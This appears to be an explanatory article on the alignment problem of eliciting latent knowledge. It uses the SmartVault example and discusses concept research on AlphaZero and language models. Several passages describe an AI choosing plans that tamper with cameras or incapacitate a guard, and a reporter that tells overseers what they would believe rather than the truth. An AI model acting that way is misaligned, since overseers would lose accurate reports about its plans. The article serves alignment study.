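# Human Concepts and the AI's Own Concepts: What an AI Must Explain When Its Overseer Cannot Follow

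## What does an overseer need to know when an AI's plan is beyond them?

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend. It arises when an AI has learnt more about some part of the world than its overseer, the person or group who must judge its plans or the results it predicts for them. Researchers call this knowledge latent because the AI uses it to make good predictions without stating it in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem.

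An overseer can have the same data as an AI and still know less. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and lidar (laser ranging) signals to a person. The person receives the same data points as the drone's AI but cannot interpret them, so they may know much less than the AI about what is nearby and how far away it is. The person does at least understand the concepts involved, such as distance.

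An AI may also represent the world using concepts its overseer does not have. In this field, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the concepts of one ontology have no simple counterpart in another. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that thinks in atoms while its overseers think in rigid bodies and fluids, though they do not offer this as a forecast. An overseer might want such an AI to explain its model of the world, or might settle for true answers to questions they can already ask.

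### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to coordinate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show if the system carries out a given sequence of actions, based on the footage so far. A search procedure runs many candidate sequences through the predictor. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast has a high predicted rating.

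Many action sequences are too complex for a person to follow, but nobody has to understand them because the ratings depend on the forecast video. This lets the system use defences no person could have designed, but it also means that a sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or sends the camera a false picture, earns the same rating as one that stops the thief. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The system needs no ill will to arrive at such a plan, because it selects for footage that looks good.

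More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but don't rely on them because they want methods that work even in the worst case, where a sophisticated enough plan defeats every sensor at once. They would count a guard who enters the vault and writes a report as another sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

They hope to use the predictor's internal computation. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, the tampering must be represented somewhere in that computation. So they propose adding a reporter, a component that uses the computation to answer questions. In their sketch, the reporter is a second output of the same network, and it shares all the processing the predictor does to work out what is happening before it produces a video. The overseer asks, "Is the diamond still on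 the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "No", the overseer can reject the plan, whatever the footage looks like, without learning how the theft works.

### Two models of one room

What would a true answer consist of, if the predictor has no concept of a diamond on a pedestal? To make this tractable the report pictures both the predictor and the overseer as reasoning with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, drawn as nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The net specifies how probable each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

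P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the action sequence, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, and reads off the node for future footage. The nodes in between may represent something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as specific as the voltage on a wire. The overseer's net has different nodes. A person who watches the whole video and sees the actions infers the values of the nodes in this second net, then uses the relevant ones to answer questions.

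No one involved believes that a large neural network, or a person, literally works this way. The defence of the picture is that a training method meant for the worst case must also handle simple predictors. As Christiano and colleagues remark, it would also be odd for a reporter to work on realistic, messy predictors but fail on this one.

The overseer has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every position (x, y, z), and each node's value is whatever occupies that position. A short procedure translates between the two. It searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the overseer's options those coordinates correspond to, and sets the overseer's variable to that option. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.95 to states in which the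 diamond is at coordinates inside a pack several streets away, and 0.05 to states in which it is on the pedestal. Running the procedure on each state gives the overseer 0.95 for "inside a robber's pack" and 0.05 for "inside the SmartVault". Because a pack moves, the procedure also has to find the pack among the predictor's nodes, so even this easy translation depends on a second one for the pack.

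In general, the translation is a function h = f(z), where z stands for the values of the predictor's nodes and h for the value of one of the overseer's nodes. The report admits that it cannot specify in general what f should be, or say why it should always exist. It offers the intuition that both nets predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so f runs from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the overseer's net. For the diamond, f is a few lines long, but in the cases the report treats as most worrying, f is more complicated than the predictor itself.

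ARC calls learning this mapping the core difficulty. It acknowledges that others had studied the problem long before under the name of ontology identification, and gives much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first write-up ARC knows of is de Blanc's paper *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, on what happens to an agent's goals when its model of the world changes. John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's model. ARC regards this as essentially the same problem. Earlier researchers often wanted a translation robust enough for strange edge cases, but ARC wants only right answers in cases as plain as a tampered camera.

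### Two reporters with the same test score

A reporter that applies f is a direct translator. It maps the predictor's own beliefs into the overseer's concepts, filling in the overseer's net with what the overseer *should* believe given what the predictor has inferred. A human simulator can also produce plausible answers, but it takes only the footage so far, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and fills in the net with what the overseer *would* believe after seeing them. The two reporters answer the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal as follows.

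| What happens in the vault | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that no viewer could detect | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

Developers train a reporter by rewarding answers that match labels provided by people. People can confidently label the cases in the first two rows, where the two reporters give the same answers and so earn the same scores. Their answers differ only in the last row, where someone watching the video would give the wrong label. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator.

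Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this. They consider an evaluator who rewards answers according to their own best guess and makes no mistakes during training, but would make one in some situation that training does not cover. If the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally on the training cases, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem does not give a probability for this. The result is stronger when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, because every sufficiently capable agent is then a simulator. Any method that favours the direct translator therefore has to use something besides the answers.

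The proof assumes that the AI and its overseer share one set of variables, so the ambiguity between the two reporters arises even without an ontology mismatch. A mismatch creates a further problem, which Friedl and colleagues leave open. If a variable corresponds to nothing in the AI's model, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about it.

### An obscure theft and a missing diamond

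The SmartVault's plans can be far stranger than taping a photograph to a lens. The report describes a hypothetical attack that exploits a fact about transistors. Through physical principles nobody has discovered, conditions that look innocuous to any person corrupt the camera system's memory. A step-by-step account of that theft would not help the overseer, who lacks the concepts to follow it.

Cotra and her co-authors note that an overseer who cannot follow how something happens may still understand the outcome. The events leading up to the theft may be beyond the overseer, but afterward the overseer can easily understand that the diamond is not in the room. The same holds when the stakes are larger, as in their example of a complicated factory that AIs are building in Tanzania. The overseer may have no hope of following its engineering but can still understand the statement that it makes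 tiny drones designed to kill people.

Some outcomes are ambiguous. If someone replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, people might disagree about whether a robbery had taken place. The report sets such cases aside and counts a reporter as a failure only when the question is about something concrete, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model has the information needed to answer correctly.

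That last condition can fail. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers a plan that tampers with every sensor and feeds each one the data it would have recorded had the system done nothing. It argues that some reasonable predictor designs would then answer "Yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there, wherever it really was. The predictor only has to get the sensor readings right, and once those no longer depend on the real diamond, it can do so without keeping track of the diamond. It would then have no latent knowledge of the theft for a reporter to pass on. But the forecast does depend on the tampering, so an honest reporter might be unable to say where the diamond is and still be able to say that the camera has stopped showing the room. For most overseers, that would be reason enough to reject the plan.

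### Three things to ask of the AI

An overseer reviewing the transistor plan could demand much more or much less of the AI. The smallest demand is that the AI answer questions in the overseer's own concepts, such as whether the diamond is in the room and whether the camera is showing what is there, without having to explain the fact about transistors. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to this demand, which they call narrow elicitation. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

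The overseer could also ask the AI to teach its concepts, so that they can follow the attack and recognise the next one like it. People learn new concepts all the time by reading, arguing and running experiments, and the report considers using AI assistants to speed this up. However, gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, may pick up a piece of knowledge much more efficiently than any process that ends with a person understanding it. For example, a future, stronger version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might also be trained to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The report considers it very plausible that this would make training significantly more expensive, but allows that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can.

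The largest demand is that the AI leave the overseer knowing everything it knows. In the Bayes-net picture, the overseer would have to adopt a net as good as the predictor's. The report examines a speculative technique for this, imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to people's own model of the world that most improves their predictions. Even if the search worked, the best net it found might contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone reasoning with that net could predict the footage very well but would still have to work out which variables bear on whether the diamond is in the room, which is the same translation the smallest demand requires. Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right translation fairly quickly, perhaps within a few years, if they could inspect such a net at leisure, but they cannot yet explain how anyone would know it was right.

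## Do AI systems really use concepts that people lack?

An overseer who can ask only about diamonds and cameras loses little if the AI thinks in much the same terms. Christiano and colleagues describe three ways its terms might differ. In the first, the AI uses lower-level concepts than its overseers. It might think about atoms where they think about rigid bodies, or about vibrating strings where they think about the particles of today's physics. ARC expects such cases to be among the easier ones, because scientists could track how the lower-level parts make up the familiar structures.

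In the second case, the AI's concepts are higher-level. It might make long-term forecasts from principles about memes and society that don't mention what any individual wants or believes. Someone could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals. But the AI would also be good at predicting what individuals say, which is what a human simulator needs to do. A reporter might therefore learn to pass on those predictions instead of translating the principles.

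ARC worries most about a third kind, called "messy". The AI's concepts are neither higher- nor lower-level than ours, and a person might not recognise them as abstractions. Rules about how to think might be mixed with beliefs about the world, or the AI might reason from a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. ARC's example is a large language model, in which researchers recognise some structures and computations but fail to recognise many others. ARC considers it possible that such a model mostly uses human concepts that nobody has located yet, or that some of its thinking is quite alien and has no short explanation.

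When researchers cannot describe part of a network, either nobody has labelled it yet or no human concept fits it. Only the second case is an ontology mismatch, and establishing one requires stronger evidence than a missing label.

### Patterns in photographs

Some of that stronger evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier now puts it in the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether the alterations carry real information about the class.

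In one experiment, researchers faintly altered photographs so that a classifier mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and then relabeled each photograph with the classifier's mistaken answer. To a person, most of the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels. Only the faint alterations linked the training photographs to their labels, so patterns of that sort must also help predict the class of an unaltered photograph.

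People can compute these patterns and measure how well they predict, but see nothing cat-like in them. The patterns are a small, well-documented case of a model predicting with features for which people have no concept. A network that relies on them can still answer a question about a human concept, and will usually be right about whether an ordinary photograph shows a cat.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

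A classifier learns its categories from human labels. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learnt chess only by playing against itself, so any human concept in its network must have come from the game. When paired with a search procedure, the network plays better than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the network.

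They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones score how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers took many concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote such scores by hand, and added 116 of their own.

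To find out whether the network represents a concept, they trained a probe, a small model that tries to calculate the concept's value from the network's activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer). AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. If z is the list of activations after one block, the probe's estimate is

g(z) = w · z + b

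where w is a list of weights and b a constant. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them towards zero, so the probe can draw on only a small part of the network. McGrath and his co-authors kept the probe this simple on purpose, because a more powerful one might work out the concept for itself instead of finding it in the network.

For concepts with a continuous range of values, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. The score was

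r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers also ran probes on the raw board, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. The comparison with the raw board matters because the board already contains all the information about the position. The network cannot add any, but it can put a fact into a form that a simple calculation can read.

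The probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. They also recovered whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was computing at least one move ahead. But probe scores were low throughout for several facts about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and stayed near zero for a few concepts.

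A probe can score low even when AlphaZero has the concept. Suppose the network marks a threatened queen with a positive activation on the queen's square. A probe limited to a few activations will cover the squares where queens are most often threatened and miss the rest, although the network has the information for all of them. This restriction may affect pawns most, as there are usually more of them on the board than of any other piece. A high score doesn't prove that the network has the human concept either, since the probe may have detected something else that usually goes with it. The usual remedy is to change one thing and hold everything else fixed, but chess concepts are too entangled for that. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check.

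Among the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score, twelve estimates were too favourable to White. In all twelve positions, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange of pieces is over, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The two programs therefore use slightly different concepts of a good position, but the difference took only a few sentences to explain once someone had looked at the twelve boards.

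This study started from a list of human concepts, so it could not find any concept missing from that list. Schut and colleagues' *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) started from AlphaZero instead and found that its games encode features absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters were then able to learn some of these.

A move in Go is weaker evidence. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the move may have come from a general concept unknown to people, and say that nobody has yet understood that concept. But AlphaGo could also have found the move simply by calculating further than its opponent. The paper assumes, rather than shows, that people and machines conceptualise the world differently.

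### What a language model is ready to say

Language models learn from human writing, so they ought to share more of our concepts than AlphaZero does. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which of a model's internal representations the model could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work to general readers by comparing the model with the human brain. We can describe a plan to go shopping, but our brains also adjust our posture without our noticing. The researchers worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key experiments on two related models.

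A representation counts as verbalizable if it makes the model more likely to produce some particular word, now or later, on average across many different contexts. The averaging separates what the model is generally ready to talk about from what it happens to say in one conversation. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long vector of activations, which successive layers update until the last layer turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed how a small change to the vector there would affect the final vector at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

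J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is t or a later position. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final scoring step gives every token its own direction at layer ℓ. The J-space consists of the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

Changing these directions changes what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active just before the answer. They replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", and the model said "Rugby". Across many concepts, only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's representation lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the representation did so in only 5%.

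The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. For a second estimate, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each active on only some inputs. At most about 15% of these features lay in the J-space, excluding those that simply cause the model to output a particular next word.

The researchers looked at features well outside the J-space and found mostly syntax and bookkeeping. One responds to the variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third to section headings in papers. People have concepts for all of these, so we shouldn't conclude that the other 85% are alien.

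A model can use an ordinary human concept without putting it in verbalizable form, so a concept's absence from that form does not show that people lack it. In an experiment on line breaks, researchers gave a model a passage with lines of roughly equal width and had it continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds, yet no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the number directly, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. The pattern held across eleven passages.

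The method also cannot discover a concept that has no name, because every direction it finds belongs to a token. Even "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in material an AI reads, shows up only as two separate words. A more abstract concept might be spread over many words, and a reader of the results would miss it. At some positions the top words made no sense to the researchers, who cannot say whether the words reflected noise, a concept without a one-word name, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise. They did not measure how often this happens. Any messy concepts of the kind ARC fears would be among these unreadable results or in the features outside the J-space, and the study does not establish what share of either they might make up.

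The most encouraging result for an overseer is that this model seems to rely on concepts with names when it has to combine facts in a new way. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represents "spider" before answering "8", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every position across a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on such two-step questions fell almost to zero. It could still classify the sentiment of a text and pick out answers from a passage nearly as well as before. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic thinking has to pass through the J-space, and they warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass it.

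It is unclear how far this applies to the SmartVault. The researchers suggest that words may have a privileged place in a language model because they are all it can output and most of what it takes in. They expect that a model that also generates images might develop a visual component to its workspace. If they are right, a predictor trained on camera footage would be less likely than Claude to store its conclusions in a form close to human words.

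### Missing labels and misleading ones

The lack of a label for a concept is weak evidence that people lack the concept. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined BERT and ELMo, two language models that turn text into representations for other programs to use. The researchers gave a classifier a yes-or-no task and made it sort the examples into subclasses, without specifying what those should be. Some subclasses matched categories that linguists already used, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others drew distinctions that were missing from the standard annotations but that anyone can understand, such as the one between large and small numbers.

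A label can also hide a difference between a model's concept and the human one. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues say that the familiar word encourages people to assume the model's concept is the same as their own, when it probably differs in systematic ways. They propose inventing new words for machine concepts, partly to guard against this. Researchers looking at the errors found such a difference in how AlphaZero evaluates positions with a queen under attack.

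People can also lack a concept that they are able to form. Hewitt and colleagues allow that existing language may be able to describe any machine concept, if the description can be long enough. But they argue that without the word "house", people would have to repeat the whole description every time the subject came up, and could not build on the word to make "houseboat" or "courthouse". Length is a more pressing problem for the SmartVault's overseer, because an accurate description that takes a year to read is useless if they must decide today whether to approve a plan.

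The image patterns come closest to a concept that people cannot form, since people can calculate them exactly and still see nothing in them. The chess evidence mostly shows concepts that people had not formed yet or had formed slightly differently. For large language models, we cannot yet tell from the evidence how much of what researchers cannot read consists of familiar concepts.

### Why good predictors might share concepts

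Some researchers expect these gaps to close as AI systems improve, a view that Hewitt and colleagues call "automatic convergence" and argue against. Its supporters point out that language models could barely write a coherent paragraph a few years ago and now write poetry and code, so the range of concepts they share with people has grown quickly. If it keeps growing with larger models and more data, little will be left to translate. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this trend covers a period when machines were catching up with people, and that once systems can do what no person can, as AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold already do, their concepts are likely to diverge from human concepts again.

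Evidence that separately trained systems converge on the same concepts is mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compares models trained separately on images and on text, and reports that larger models agree more closely on which items are similar. But people chose which photographs to take and which sentences to write, and those choices could explain some of the agreement. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learns without human games. When McGrath and colleagues trained it a second time, human chess concepts developed in the network in much the same way as before. However, two runs of one program on one game are a narrow test, and AlphaZero did not simply come to favour openings in the same order as people did. It also seems to evaluate material imbalances differently from Stockfish.

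We can use mathematics to determine more definitely when two predictors must share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables. It examines when a variable in one agent's model must be a function of the variables in the other's.

Call the observations X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable Λ is an exact natural latent if it meets two conditions:

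- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one says nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose the first agent's model contains such a Λ, and the second agent's model contains a variable Γ that meets only the mediation condition. Then Λ must be a function of Γ. For any fixed value of Γ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But they are also always equal, because both equal Λ, and independent quantities that are always equal can take only one value. Each value of Γ therefore allows only one value of Λ, so anyone who knows Γ can in principle work out Λ.

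Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and someone flips it in two batches. A single flip from either batch reveals which coin it is, and once that is known, neither batch gives any more information about the other. Both of these conditions hold exactly. Anyone who predicts the flips correctly using a hidden variable that accounts for the connection between the batches could work out from that variable which coin it is.

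An ordinary bent coin meets the conditions only approximately. Suppose its bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 before any flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation still holds exactly. Redundancy very nearly holds, because either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias precisely. If the first batch has 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the estimated bias is 0.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.005, and a second batch of the same length would give a similarly precise estimate.

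A predictor that has no concept of bias can count the heads in the first batch and use the total to forecast the second. This works perfectly well because the total contains all the information in the first batch that helps predict the second. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips, someone could translate the total into a bias almost exactly. After 7 heads in 10, both this predictor and a person who thinks in terms of bias would give the next flip a probability of 2/3 of landing heads, but the total leaves the bias uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. With so few flips, the redundancy condition fails, and the two predictors don't share the concept even though they agree on every forecast.

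Natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. The paper shows that two observations have an exact natural latent only if they become independent once we know the value of some deterministic constraint linking them. In the trick coin example, the constraint is that both batches show the same face. Most interesting cases, like the bent coin, are approximate.

The theorem applies in both directions between an AI and its overseer. If the overseer's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of the AI's variables, which is what a direct translator needs. If one of the AI's concepts is a natural latent, it is a function of the overseer's variables, so the overseer could in principle define it even if nobody has named it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find either function or to tell how long it would be. It also requires the AI and the overseer to agree about probabilities,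 but people want an AI predictor because it forecasts things they cannot, so the two will disagree about the probabilities of some observations.

The diamond's position looks like a good natural latent while the SmartVault's cameras are working. Either of two cameras shows whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and once that is known, the remaining flicker in one picture gives little information about the other. If the AI chooses a plan that feeds both cameras a false picture, neither picture determines where the diamond is. The redundancy condition then fails, so the AI's variables are no longer guaranteed to determine where the diamond is.

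## Does an AI have to explain its model of the world to its overseer?

ARC asks an AI to answer some of its overseer's questions honestly, but does not require it to explain every concept the overseer lacks before the overseer approves a plan. Christiano and colleagues define narrow elicitation as getting answers to questions that already mean something to the overseer, in cases where anyone who knew the facts would see only one right answer. This excludes disputes about definitions and explanations of new concepts. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that the overseer has no way to ask about.

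Under this definition, the overseer has to understand the question, but the answer only has to be clear to someone who knows what happened, which may be only the AI. After the transistor attack, for example, no person could tell from the footage whether the diamond was still in the vault. But everyone understands the question, and anyone who had followed the theft would answer "No".

ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety, and would start with it even if it expected to need something more ambitious later.

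### When an answer counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods by playing a kind of game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad one. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible. To keep the breaker from winning every round with a trick question, they require the breaker to show three things about the bad answer:

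- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that would clarify what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question concerns something concrete that people can easily understand, and that the situation is a central example of it and not a borderline one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

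Suppose a thief steals the diamond and leaves a perfect fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still on its pedestal. The breaker wins this round because the answer is plainly false, and the predictor understands the question and had inferred the theft. It understands the question because it can forecast what people would say about diamonds and about what counts as "still there". It forecast a picture of a diamond because it had inferred that the thief would leave a fake.

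Showing that the model knows better is the hardest part, because nobody has a formal definition of what a network knows. Christiano and colleagues instead list some signs of such knowledge. The predictor's computation should contain a feature that reliably varies with the fact in question and improves the predictor's forecasts. The model should also answer correctly when people can find out the truth for themselves. If the answer is a number, the error should be large compared with the uncertainty. They offer these signs as evidence and leave the final decision to human judgement. They think the training methods proposed so far fail so plainly that the lack of a formal definition has not yet mattered.

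An AI can meet this lenient standard without ever mentioning the fact about transistors, and even if its overseer never learns most of what the AI knows.

### AlphaZero and the beginner

A reader of the ARC report asked Christiano what the standard would mean for AlphaZero, which plays Go as well as chess. The reader imagined a version with some extra training that could explain why it chose a move or how it valued a position, and asked whether it should offer to teach its concepts to someone who, like the reader, knew almost nothing about the game.

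Christiano thought AlphaZero was a fair model for many parts of the problem, but he had a different task in mind. His version would report only what it knew about the board and the positions it had considered in its search, not why it chose a move or what it was thinking. Developers would train it to play Go and, at the same time, use answers from people to train it to answer questions about positions. They would want its answers to stay correct when the questions became too hard for those people to check.

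Christiano said that if a person knows nothing about Go, AlphaZero may have no latent knowledge that is meaningful to them, and in that case nobody should expect elicitation to do anything. He never expects elicitation to teach someone the basics. He thought it would make sense to study how AlphaZero could teach Go to a beginner, but considered that a different problem.

Christiano suggested testing the idea with weak amateur Go players, ranked around 10 kyu or lower, because people will have to question AI systems that are far better than they are. These players know that a group of stones is "alive" if the opponent cannot capture it, so they can ask whether a particular group is alive even if they cannot work out the long sequence of moves that decides it. He also wanted developers to be able to train on people's explanations of their own concepts, because nothing else would tie the words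 in a question to their meaning. In narrow elicitation, therefore, people teach their concepts to the AI.

The reader also asked whether such a system could expose an AlphaZero that someone had sabotaged by training it to play bad moves in certain circumstances. Christiano did not think so. An overseer who asks only about the board would need another way to learn why the AI acts as it does. The SmartVault's owner can often do without that knowledge, because they judge each plan by its results. Christiano also noted that board games are an imperfect test because they may not have much hidden structure to ask about. Unlike the vault's owner, who cannot see where the diamond is, both players can see every stone.

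### What teaching might cost

Christiano and colleagues require any solution to be competitive, meaning that it adds only a small amount to the computation needed to train the predictor alone. Otherwise developers would have a strong incentive to deploy the system without the safeguard. Much of their case against relying on explanation depends on this requirement.

In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the builder proposes using AI assistants to speed up "doing science", the report's name for all the ordinary ways people learn, until people can label the hard cases themselves. The proposal assumes the assistants are honest and do the best they can with the available resources. Someone who has learnt from the assistants then operates the SmartVault and records what really happened. The reporter trains on the resulting labels, which are correct even for attacks that would have fooled the same person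 before.

The breaker replies by comparing two ways of acquiring knowledge. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the predictor's internal numbers to improve its forecasts, whether or not anyone could explain what an adjustment means. Science changes people's picture of the world through steps they understand. The steps of the two processes do not correspond, so there is no reason to expect them to require the same effort to reach a given piece of knowledge, and either could require less. If science requires much more effort for some pieces, then training assistants that could teach people everything the predictor knows might take more computation than training the predictor did.

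For illustration, suppose it takes 100 units of resources to train the predictor and would take 300 more to teach people everything it has learnt, but the developers have only 10 left. They could teach people only a small part of it. A reporter that answered from that level of understanding would still be a human simulator, though it would simulate a better-educated human. It would agree with every label people gave but miss any attack that relied on the rest of what the predictor had learnt.

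Christiano and colleagues support the claim that explanation takes more resources only by comparing a future AlphaFold with a model that can also explain how proteins fold. They call the claim very plausible but have not measured or proved it. They allow that a builder might still refute it, though they cannot see how. Whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some fact by a particular method, the breaker can simply say "no", and it is hard to catch the breaker in a contradiction.

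That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on teaching. This rule is fair when searching for methods that work in the worst case, where one possible failure is enough to reject a proposal, but it gives little evidence of how often teaching would take too many resources in practice. ARC gives an example where science might do better than gradient descent: an AI that thinks in terms of a deeper physics, whose structures people could trace up to familiar objects. Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would push methods for improving human understanding as far as they could, but they don't want safety to depend on those methods succeeding.

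### A better model with no diamond in it

If people learn too slowly, gradient descent could search for the knowledge on their behalf. This is the purpose of imitative generalisation, the speculative technique that looks for the best available change to people's own model of the world. A network first learns to predict how a person, with AI assistants to help, would forecast footage after making a given change. A search then looks for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. For a change c and recorded videos v₁ to vₙ, one way to write the quantity to maximise is

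log P(c) + log P(v₁ | c) + … + log P(vₙ | c)

where P(c) is how probable people consider the change, and P(vᵢ | c) is the probability they would give to video i after adopting it.

The penalty favours models that people find believable, but it appears only once in the sum, while every video adds another term. With enough videos, a small advantage in prediction can therefore outweigh a large penalty. For example, if a very strange model gains 0.01 per video over a familiar one, it gains 10,000 over a million videos.

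Christiano and colleagues would like the search to return a change that adds an account of transistors and leaves the "diamond" and "robber" nodes as they were. People could then understand the transistor attack and label it correctly. In the worst case, the best model has neither node. Or it might keep them but change what they mean, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. For example, the "diamond" node might come to stand for whatever makes the camera show a diamond, and a person using that model would confidently approve the theft.

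People who adopted a model without those nodes would still have to find the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code for a simulation in which we live, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code and the video, we might match parts of the code to everyday things much sooner, and the right match might then seem obvious. But Christiano and colleagues cannot say how people would recognise the right match in every case.

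This objection is stronger than the one about resources. Teaching might come to require fewer resources, but if a complete account of the AI's model can leave out the diamond, the overseer needs an honest translation even after the AI has explained everything. However, the objection applies only when people adopt the whole model at once. If they learn it through steps they understand, they keep using "diamond" in the same sense throughout. ARC fears this slower route would take too many resources, so the case against explanation needs both arguments.

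An AI trained by gradient descent might keep people's general picture of the world and add only narrow models, such as one of how transistors behave. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but set it aside because, in the worst case, an AI quickly builds a broad, extremely useful picture that people cannot understand. They do not argue that every real system will do this.

### Knowing everything the AI knows

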